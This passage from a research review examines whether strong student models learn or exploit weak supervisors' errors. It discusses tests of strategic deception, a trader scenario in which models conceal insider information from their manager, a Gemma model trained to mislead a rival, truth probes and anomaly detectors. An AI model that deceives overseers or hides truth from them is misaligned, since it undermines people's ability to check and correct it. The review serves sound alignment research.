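The second method gave less weight to uncertain labels. A label with probability p had weight |2p − 1|, so a label of 0.95 counted nine times as much as one of 0.55. This also had little effect. Like the filter, it weakens the training signal on the items where the student most needs a stronger one.

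In the third approach, the weak supervisor trained a model of intermediate ability, which then labelled items for Mistral 7B. Only this last step used the helpfulness data. The final student was more accurate than when the weak supervisor taught it directly, and its deception score was consistently lower, though still far from zero.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some items that the first supervisor's did not, which makes it harder for the student to deceive on those items. That extra knowledge would also give the student better labels on them, and hence a wider margin. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the student more confident labels without changing its supervisor's knowledge.

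### Confident mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots

The closest follow-up has no second goal. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, asked how often a student is confidently wrong on items where its supervisor is uncertain. Their blind-spot measure is

blind-spot score = confident student errors where the supervisor is uncertain ÷ all student errors

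In the main analysis, the student makes a confident error when it gives the right reply a probability below 0.25, and the supervisor is uncertain when it gives that reply a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The measure leaves out items on which both models are confidently wrong, since the student may have copied those errors from the supervisor.

The supervisor was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. The researchers trained each either by fine-tuning on preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which gave four combinations. They ran all four combinations on two harmlessness datasets, with 5,000 items each for the supervisor, the student and the test, and averaged the results over three runs.

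| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Student's variance | Blind-spot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.088 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.025 | 0.023 |
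| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Fine-tuning | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.050 | 0.073 |

The variance measures how widely the student's confidence is spread. Of the quantities Osooli and colleagues examined, it correlated most strongly with the blind-spot score, with a rank correlation of 0.929 over the eight settings and 0.893 without the extreme fourth row. A theoretical bound on the student's overall error had a correlation of 0.833. The researchers propose the variance as an early warning, but they have not tested whether reducing it makes students safer.

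Some of this association follows from the definitions, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 has low variance and can never be confidently wrong. Variance also does not fully explain the scores, since the student with the second-highest variance has the highest score on HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that how a supervisor is trained changes where its blind spots are.

A broader version of the measure also counts items on which the supervisor is confidently wrong, and it shows that similar training can lead to different kinds of failure. When both models learned by reinforcement on PKU-SafeRLHF, the broad score was 0.486, and nearly all the confident errors it counts were in blind spots. On HH-RLHF, the broad score was 0.300 and the blind-spot score was 0.073. About three-quarters of those errors were on items the supervisor also got confidently wrong, which looks more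 like copying.

A more basic reason not to read these results as deception is that many of the blind-spot errors may come from students that never learned the task. The students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the test items, about as often as if they had guessed, and the study has no ceiling model to show whether they could have done better. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, begin with items that a well-trained copy of the student gets right. Osooli and colleagues' test may understate the students' ability, because it compares the probabilities of two given replies and a model can write good replies without ranking others well. They call their measure a way to find risky regions, "rather than a definitive proof of strategic intent".

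Other papers have tended to accept the earlier finding without retesting it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which lets a student ignore some of its supervisor's labels, mentions weak-to-strong deception as a possible threat to its method. In their study of overfitting, Shi and colleagues describe the phenomenon as strong models fitting weak models' noisy labels. This is a much more modest claim, because it doesn't require the strong model to respond to what its supervisor doesn't know.

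Yang and colleagues' design lacks a control student trained on true harmlessness labels together with the helpfulness data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, and finds that the two goals conflict inside a single model even without a weak supervisor. The control student would therefore probably lose some items too. If its losses were just as concentrated on items that the weak model does not know, the weak labels could not be the cause. Those items might be the ones where the two goals conflict most.

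### What would justify the word "deceive"?

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires an intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by its effects and requires a reproducible pattern that points to learned or optimised behaviour. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, also use a broad definition, under which deceptive outputs systematically create or maintain false beliefs in whoever receives them. For the narrower category of strategic deception, they ask for evidence that

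- the system pursues an objective
- it represents the fact that misleading the recipient would serve that objective
- it chooses its output for that reason.

Yang and colleagues' experiments don't clearly meet even the broad definition of deception, because the supervisor never receives the student's answers and so can't form a false belief from them. The experiments also provide none of the evidence needed to show strategic deception. When a student gets an item wrong that a better-trained copy gets right, this shows that the student's training lost a correct answer, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also distinguishes strategic deception from a model simply being incorrect.

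The evidence for strategic deception in other settings is broader but also limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews seven evaluations of strategic deception and rates four as weakly plausible, two as speculative and one as weakly implausible. In most of the studies, researchers told models to pursue a deceptive goal or strongly guided them towards one, so the results provide little evidence about whether training alone would produce deception.

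*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how to test whether someone else's ignorance affects a model's answers. The model plays a trader who has acted on secret information about a merger. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had received such information. In one version, the prompt says that Amy already knows, and in the other she knows only what the trader reports. The trader earns no extra money by concealing the information in either version.

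Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, preferred the false answer more strongly when Amy did not know, by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of this difference depended heavily on the wording of the question.

| Model | Effect with positively worded questions | Effect with negatively worded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 59 points | 8 points |
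| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 points | 1 point |

So a model can respond to another party's ignorance, at least when the prompt describes it. A student in weak-to-strong training would have to infer that ignorance from the labels, which is harder. Shkolnikov measured the models' preferences from probabilities, before any words were sampled, so random sampling could not have produced the difference. Yang and colleagues also compared probabilities, but they did not include a comparison in which only the supervisor's knowledge changed.

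Such a comparison would be easy to add. An experimenter could keep the labels and the conflict the same and tell one group of students, in the prompt, that their supervisor can judge medicine but not law, and tell another group the reverse. Since the labels are identical, uncertain labels could not explain a difference between the groups. The students would need to follow instructions better than GPT-2 does.

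| Test | If thin margins are the cause | If the student responds to its supervisor's ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Compare items on which the student was equally confident before the conflict | Losses are equally common whether or not the supervisor knows the item | Losses are more common where the supervisor is ignorant |
| Change only the description of what the supervisor knows | Losses stay on the same items | Losses move to the topics described as unknown |
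| Find where the student represents its supervisor's knowledge, and alter it | No effect on which items it loses | Losses move to match the altered representation |

The comparison at equal confidence can be run on saved predictions from experiments like Yang and colleagues', without new training. It is the weakest of these tests, because items can differ in ways that confidence does not capture. Altering the representation would be the most direct test. *From Hallucination to Scheming* argues that a strategically deceptive model should encode the recipient's beliefs and the value of misrepresenting things to them, but finding such a representation in a student would be difficult.

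A student that models its supervisor's ignorance is not necessarily deceiving anyone. It could use that knowledge to discount unreliable labels, as a developer would want. A human simulator also needs some idea of what its supervisor will miss, just to predict the labels. Evidence of deception would also have to show that the student makes more mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots when misleading the supervisor benefits the student than when it does not.

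Shkolnikov also tried to vary the advantage, by making concealment either protect the trader's profits or forfeit them. The result was inconclusive, because checks suggested that the models had not represented the payoffs reliably. In another test, the prompt gave the models a reason to conceal the source of the trade but no method. Adding an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Giving these models a motive had much less effect than giving them the tactic. The students in Yang and colleagues' experiments had neither a stated motive to mislead their supervisor nor a tactic for doing so.

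## Does a student that repeats the errors still represent the right answer?

A student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may have lost the ability to judge those items, or it may still work out the right answer internally and then give a different one. In the second case, the error rule has changed only the student's output, so a developer might be able to recover the right answer from the student's internal state or undo the damage with a small correction.

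Whether the student still represents the right answer depends on the kind of error rule it copies. It must still compute the right answer to reproduce an inverted rule, but it no longer needs to if the rule is based on tone.

Researchers usually look for the right answer with a linear probe, a simple classifier like the one OpenAI used in its SciQ test. The probe multiplies each of the model's activations (the numbers a layer produces as it processes a text) by a weight, and classifies the item as true if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights on items with known answers and usually score the probe by its AUC, the measure used in the medical image experiments. An AUC of 0 means that the probe ranks every false item above every true one.

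### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when a certain name appeared in the prompt. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained eight pretrained models on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed an error rule when it contained "Bob".

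| Question | When Bob's label is "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | It is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | It lies east of the prime meridian |
| Did this author write this book? | The author's first name is right |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high |

Except on the arithmetic tasks, a model could give most of Bob's answers without working out the right ones. Yet probes trained on correct labels identified the right answers almost as well when the prompt named Bob as when it named Alice, with an AUC of 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's.

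A developer would not have correct labels for the questions a model gets wrong, so the more important test is whether a probe trained on questions that people can check also works on questions they can't. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe reached an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between them. When the questions did not get harder, it recovered 89%.

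The truth was easiest to read in the middle layers. In later layers, some probes trained on Alice's questions followed Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's accuracy on Alice's easy questions was nearly as high as in the best layer, a rule that requires no labels for Bob's questions. Probes also recovered more from more capable models, which is encouraging for weak-to-strong training. Varied wording made the task harder. For Mistral 7B, the average recovery across all the probing methods fell from 63% of the gap to 41% when each question used one of at least ten phrasings.

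The setup makes the truth unusually easy to preserve. The training that taught each model Bob's errors also taught it to answer correctly for Alice, on the same kind of question and in the same format. A student in weak-to-strong training sees only its supervisor's labels, with no name in the prompt to indicate which are wrong.

### Flagging answers instead of correcting them

A less ambitious approach is to flag the items on which a model behaves unusually. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from the usual pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, although they were built without any of Bob's questions.

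But every normal question mentioned Alice, so the detector may have been responding only to the absence of her name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the experiment with 16 names for each character. They trained their detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on others. A detector based on distance from the usual activations had an average AUC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, average results were good on arithmetic but close to chance on the other tasks.

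Some of those failures are unsurprising, because on several tasks Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two characters. But detection was also poor on the questions about city populations and review sentiment, where Llama had learned to do so. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

The detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they disagree, so they were mostly detecting which character was in the prompt, not whether the answer was wrong. If a supervisor mislabeled some long answers, a detector could respond to their length, but the long answers that the supervisor labeled correctly would share that feature.

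### Models trained only on falsehoods

Training only on wrong answers is closer to the case of a student whose supervisor is always wrong about some topic. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly. However, fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in a model's activations whatever the data contain, and the probes did little better than guessing on reworded questions. The experiment also did not test whether the models trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones.

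Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested the model with a truth probe trained on unrelated general-knowledge questions. For most of the claims, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the correct version as false. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

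Consistent false training can therefore change more than a model's output. But a reversed probe result does not prove that the model no longer represents the truth. Slocum and colleagues got a similar reversal just by telling the model in its prompt that a false claim was true, and a model prompted this way often abandoned the claim when challenged.

They also ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model after teaching it 20 false and 20 true claims. This time they trained probes to separate true statements from false, including the implanted claims, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events the model had little or no information about.

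Even the successes may not mean that the model still represented the truth. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up on this, and they included the implanted true claims partly to guard against such cues.

These experiments taught isolated facts through long, detailed documents. A supervisor's "correct" or "incorrect" label contains far less information, so it may do less to overwrite what a student learned in pretraining. The results still suggest that a plausible mistake about a topic the student learned little about is more likely to replace the truth than a mistake that conflicts with much of its pretraining data.

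### Right answers lost at the last step

Sometimes a probe is unnecessary because the right answer is already visible in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the rest contained a single change that made it wrong, but the model answered yes every time.

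A probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, even for types of argument it had not been trained on. The gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also distinguished them, with an AUC of 0.89. The model scored "yes" above "no" for every conclusion, but generally by a wider margin for valid ones. Moving the cut-off between the two answers therefore raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples raised it about as much.

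Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between probe and output scores to separate three conditions.

| Condition | Model's output scores | Probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Rank items well | Ranks items well | A different cut-off |
| Concealed | Rank items no better than guessing | Ranks items well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Rank items poorly | Ranks items poorly | Nothing they tested |

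The last condition occurred when a model had to follow long routes across a grid. The output scores had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover. In the logic task, the probe's advantage over the output scores was 0.08 for the smallest model and only 0.01 for one with 8 billion parameters.

The models in this experiment had not learned from a faulty supervisor, but the comparison would be just as useful for one that had. Suppose a student has learned to accept every long answer. If it is still more confident about the correct ones, a stricter cut-off for long answers would fix many of its errors. A student that had learned to reverse the verdict on long answers would instead be most confident about the wrong ones. No cut-off could fix that ranking, but someone who knew the error rule could reverse it.

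Tests of this kind also need to check how much can be predicted from the text alone. In the logic task, word overlap between the conclusion and the premises had an AUC of 0.76. When models wrote their own answers instead of judging given ones, ten simple features of the visible text matched or outperformed a probe. Some published evidence of hidden knowledge may therefore come from information visible in the answer.

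### Looking for truth without labels

If every available label might be wrong, a natural idea is to find the truth without labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, gives a model two versions of each claim, one ending in "true" and the other in "false". It then looks for a probe that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Let p₁ be the probe's probability for the first version and p₀ its probability for the second. The search minimises the average of

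(p₁ + p₀ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₀)²

A probe that detects truth gives a correct claim p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0, so both terms are zero. If the prompt also reports a professor's opinion, a probe that detects whether the professor agrees with the claim gives equally confident and opposite scores, so its terms are also zero. The formula scores both probes equally, so the result depends on which feature stands out more in the activations.

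Canavan and colleagues tested how much this matters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried contrast-consistent search, several other methods that use no labels, a probe trained only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and combinations of these. The mathematics problems, with the distracting features described earlier, came from the GSM8K dataset, the political statements from LIAR, and the comments from Civil Comments.

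| Data | What the prompt asked | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct? | A professor agrees with one | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct? | Unusual punctuation in one | Most changed by less than 5 points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct? | A different tense in one | Most changed by less than 2 points |
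| LIAR | Is the statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All but one family of methods followed the leaning more closely |
| Civil Comments | Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All but one method followed toxicity at least about as closely |

The professor's opinion did the most harm, and it is also the feature most like a supervisor's opinion. In LIAR, the same methods did well when the prompt specified political leaning, but this was a coincidence, because they found the leaning whether or not the prompt specified it.

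The methods also had problems under other realistic conditions. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, almost every method was poor at telling safe commands from malicious ones, with an AUC of 0.75 or less. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The methods' scores were also about as confident for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for mathematics, so a confident score is weak evidence that a method has found a fact.

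No method was reliable across these tests, which did not include fine-tuning methods or models trained on a supervisor's errors. Such training could make the error rule stand out even more. Results from the quirky models give some support for this worry. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. The additional unlabelled data made the method worse, even though its main attraction is that it can use such data.

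### A preference that no search can find

Searching for consistency works much better when the intent is something the model already has a clear concept of. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label a whole dataset themselves. Their method searches for labels with a high value of

α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. Labeling two different answers to the same sum "correct" is a contradiction, for example. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves.

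Models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models fine-tuned on true labels when judging school mathematics and common misconceptions. They did better on helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained on crowd workers' labels. The result on misconceptions is particularly encouraging because a set of labels reflecting common beliefs could also have been consistent.

Wen and colleagues then designed a task the method could not solve. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun and created pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun". The model had to choose the better poem without seeing any of the person's choices, and it did no better than guessing. A language model can easily spot the word, but nothing in the model or the prompt indicated that this person preferred poems about the sun.

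The experiment shows a limit of training without a supervisor. A student can learn its supervisor's mistakes from labels, but the labels may also be its only information about an unusual intent. Discarding them may be worthwhile for mathematics, where correctness is a familiar concept that does not depend on who is asking. But some feedback is unavoidable if the student has to follow a company's own safety policy or a person's taste.

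### When the probe picks up the supervisor's verdict

Probes trained on correct labels have a related weakness if those labels cover only the items that the supervisor judges well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling an ally the true value and a rival the false one. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to mislead the rival every time.

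Jayabahu trained a probe to find the true value in conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. In the final layer, its AUC was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. It would be easy to conclude that the reward had erased the truth. But with allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which of them a probe will learn. With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

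AUC for the rewarded answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

The same probe therefore detected the rewarded answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. A probe also trained on conversations with rivals, with the true values as labels, reached 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, so the change in labels may not explain all of the improvement.

Under the length rule, a probe trained only on short answers could learn either the truth or the supervisor's verdict. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator.

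Testing the probe on more items of the same kind does not show whether it tracks the truth. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model instructed to mislead rivals. Both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 for the truth and the other had 0.080.

The choice of layer can help. In the models that Jayabahu charted, even the probes that ended up backwards had matched the truth perfectly at some earlier layer, which agrees with the results for the quirky models. A developer who has no checked examples of supervisor mistakes could therefore start with the middle layers, but could not directly confirm that the probe matched the truth.

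The prompt states the secret value, so the probe's perfect scores may come from finding a copy of it rather than from knowledge that survived deception. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. There, a probe found the value in the deeper layers of a Gemma model instructed to mislead rivals. But reward training never produced a model that reliably misled rivals in this version.

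Finding the truth with a probe also did not make the model's answers easy to correct. Jayabahu shifted the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction that the successful probe had found, and at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became true. A developer could still use the probe's answer in place of the model's, but this would not repair the model. Moving the cut-off in the logic task did repair the output, because the model's own scores already ranked the items well.

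A probe is most likely to recover the right answer from the student when the student could judge the items before training and the errors conflict with much of what it learned earlier. The probe is most trustworthy if its training data include items that the supervisor got wrong and whose right answers have been checked. Without such items, it may detect the supervisor's verdict instead, especially in the later layers or when the prompt includes the supervisor's opinion. These items are hardest to obtain for questions that the supervisor cannot judge, which is where people most need them.

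## Which training methods reduce the learning of errors?

Several training methods stop a student from copying many of a weak model's ordinary mistakes, but researchers have tried few of them on supervisors with a known bias. Every method needs evidence that particular labels may be wrong, such as the student's own confidence, a sign that the supervisor was unsure, or a small set of correct labels. A method fails when the evidence it uses doesn't reveal the supervisor's errors.

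Collecting more labels from the same supervisor does not fix its systematic errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that predicts by averaging nearby cases, which tends to smooth out sudden jumps. Extra labels from that teacher will contain the same error.

Burns and colleagues tried three general ways of restraining the student: stronger penalties on large weights, updates that change the network only slightly, and a loss function designed for noisy labels. None significantly improved on ordinary training. They also had students rephrase items and rewarded them for giving the same verdict on both versions. This made no difference on the datasets they tried, although Lang and colleagues' theory of neighbouring texts suggests it should help. These were preliminary experiments, and better tuning might change the results.

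### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The confidence loss gives the student two targets for each item, the supervisor's label and the student's own current verdict:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The student's own verdict is its probability rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

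The two terms combine into a single target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a correct answer only a 0.2 probability of being correct. The table shows where training pushes the student, assuming it rounds at 0.5.

| Student's current probability | Student's own verdict | Target in ordinary training | Target when α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
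| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the student's answer is right and the supervisor's label is wrong, and the confidence loss lets the student keep its answer. In the second row, the student has already learned the supervisor's error, so the confidence loss pushes it further towards the wrong answer than the label alone would.

For this item, the target stays below 0.5 until α reaches 0.375, about a tenth of the way through training. If the student can learn an error rule by then, the loss will preserve the error. This would explain why the confidence loss recovered almost nothing when every prompt contained the supervisor's opinion.

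On ordinary weak labels, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In a handful of settings, students agreed with their supervisors less often than they answered correctly, which by the earlier formula for error agreement means they repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' mistakes. For small students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

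The cut-off for rounding is another weakness. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counted as "correct", which suited their balanced datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions, but a biased supervisor would distort that estimate. Suppose half of all answers are correct, 40% are long, and half of the long ones are wrong. A supervisor that accepts every long answer but judges short ones correctly would label 70% of answers "correct", and the resulting cut-off would push the student to accept too many.

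### Retraining on the student's most confident items

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei tested a three-step remedy on supervisors they had deliberately biased.

1. Train the student on the supervisor's labels as usual.
2. Keep only the items on which the student is most confident, for example the top 40%.
3. Train the student again on the supervisor's labels for those items, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

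The loss in the last step is

loss = (1 − p^q) ÷ q

where p is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, each label pulls on the student with p^q times its ordinary strength. If q is 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its pull, while one with a probability of 0.1 keeps only 20%.

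The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The next table gives the mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training. For example, a 5% gain would raise an accuracy of 80% to 84%. The worst group is the combination of features on which the student was least accurate, such as waterbirds on land.

| Dataset | Biased supervisor, balanced images: average | Worst group | Balanced supervisor, skewed images: average | Worst group |
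|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7% | 32.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 4.5% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.2% | Not defined | 12.2% | Not defined |

All three failures occurred when the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced. Liu, Dong and Lei also tried the confidence loss on Waterbirds, and retraining improved average accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points more than it did. This is some of the best evidence that a method can beat the confidence loss when the supervisor is biased.

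When the supervisor was biased, selecting which images to retrain on helped more than using the tolerant loss. Retraining on all the images lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset, while replacing the tolerant loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1 point or less. Selection helped because the student was most confident about typical photographs, which the supervisor had nearly always labelled correctly. It excluded most of the unusual photographs, which had most of the bad labels.

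The student's confidence is a poor indicator of label accuracy when the student is confident about mislabeled items. A student that has fully learned to reverse the verdict on long answers may be as confident in those verdicts as in its others. Selecting items by confidence then keeps the wrong labels, and the tolerant loss gives them almost full weight because they match the student's predictions.

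The researchers also had information that a developer might lack. They kept at most 60% of the items when the supervisor was biased, which required knowing about the bias. They chose the remaining settings by trying several values and could set aside part of a balanced, correctly labelled test set for validation.

### Keeping the labels most likely to be right

Training items can also be filtered by the supervisor's confidence. Burns and colleagues kept the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but no longer helped once 70% to 80% were, even though the supervisor's confidence was usually well calibrated.

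A supervisor's internal state may indicate its errors better than its stated confidence does. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether the supervisor's answer was right from its activations at the end of the answer. They trained the network on a dataset with known answers, then used it to select labels on a different dataset in the same format. For multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels it selected were correct.

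The table shows results for three students. The first two rows give average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, and the third gives accuracy on competition mathematics. The training sets in each row were the same size.

| Supervisor and student | No training | Random selection of weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B and 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
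| Qwen 3, 0.6B and 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B and 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

On the multiple-choice tests, trusted labels matched true labels to within statistical error in five of eight settings and did significantly better in one. The benefit over a random selection was more than 6 points for the OLMo student but less than 1 point in mathematics.

These results are for ordinary errors made by small models. A trust function could also catch a systematic error if the dataset with known answers contained it. For example, if the supervisor misjudges long answers in both datasets, the function can learn that the supervisor's verdicts on them are unreliable. It would probably miss a bias that appears only in the new task, such as accepting any answer that agrees with the user. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their method transferred well between datasets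 with the same format but performed worse when the format changed.

Like the filter that Yang and colleagues tried, this one leaves the student without reliable examples of the items it discards.

### Training only on easy items

A developer can accept this gap and train the student only on items that people or the supervisor can judge reliably. Under the length rule, the developer would train only on short answers. Every label would then be correct, and the student would see no evidence for reversing the verdict on long answers. A preference for simple rules, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation, would be enough for the student to learn what the developer intended.

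When all the training items are easy, the labels don't cover long answers. The student has to extend what it learned to them, and it may be unable to do the harder task or may extend the wrong rule. The human simulator also fits every label on easy items. Choosing easy items offers even less protection against flattery, because raters can prefer answers that agree with them on easy questions too.

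In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, student models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, but not on the hardest ones. In a preliminary test on language tasks, the researchers had GPT-4 rank items by difficulty and trained students on correct labels for only the easiest 30% or 50%. This gave much better results on the harder items. They warn that the difficulty scores may have been noisy, which would mix some hard items into the easy set and inflate the results. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context made some of them easier for small models.

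In a more recent mathematics example from *Trust Functions*, the supervisor solved only about 4% of the competition problems in the final test, yet training on its answers to a different set of problems raised the student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues observe that their filter tends to favour easy items at first and suggest this is one reason it works. However, training on a random selection of the supervisor's answers gave 26.0%, so choosing reliable labels explains only a small part of the gain.

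### Modelling the supervisor's mistakes

A student can keep doubtful labels rather than discard them if it learns to predict the true answer and the supervisor's label separately. It could then learn that flattery raises a rating without concluding that flattery makes an answer better. At test time, it would report only its prediction of the true answer.

The difficulty is that the labels show only the second. Among answers of a given kind, let t be the share that are correct, a the supervisor's chance of accepting a correct answer, and b its chance of accepting an incorrect one. Then

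share of answers the supervisor accepts = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Suppose the supervisor accepts 80% of long answers. Very different explanations fit equally well.

| Explanation | t | a | b | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is always right | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| It accepts too many wrong answers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| It reverses every verdict | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 80% |

Answers checked by experts could show which row is correct, while more labels from the supervisor would only measure the 80% more precisely. If experts find 50 incorrect long answers and the supervisor has accepted 30 of them, b is about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.07. Collecting a sample of this size is practical for many tasks, but someone first has to suspect that length affects the supervisor's errors.

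Comparing the supervisor's verdicts on pairs of answers that differ only in length can also reveal bias. If padding an answer changes the verdict, length is influencing the supervisor, and people can detect this without knowing whether the answer is correct. A capable student might also propose likely biases for people to check, since its training data probably includes a great deal about human misjudgement.

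When there are no checked answers, the student's existing knowledge can take their place. An AI agent working for Wen and colleagues developed one such method. The untrained student is first asked which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders, and its judgments serve as a prior. The method then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of items and combines these estimates with the prior using Bayes' rule.

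Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. The probability of A falls to 31% if the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such items, but only to 73% if it is right 60% of the time. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, then uses the student's new predictions to improve the estimates.

The method gave a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. Its error model uses the supervisor's confidence, the student's own preference and how stable that preference is across prompts. It has no feature for length or flattery, so it could correct a bias toward either only to the extent that the bias showed up in those three features. The method also depends on the student's initial preferences being informative. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the improvement was only half a point, within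 the noise. They attribute this to the untrained model's preferences, which serve as the prior and were too weak to correct many labels.

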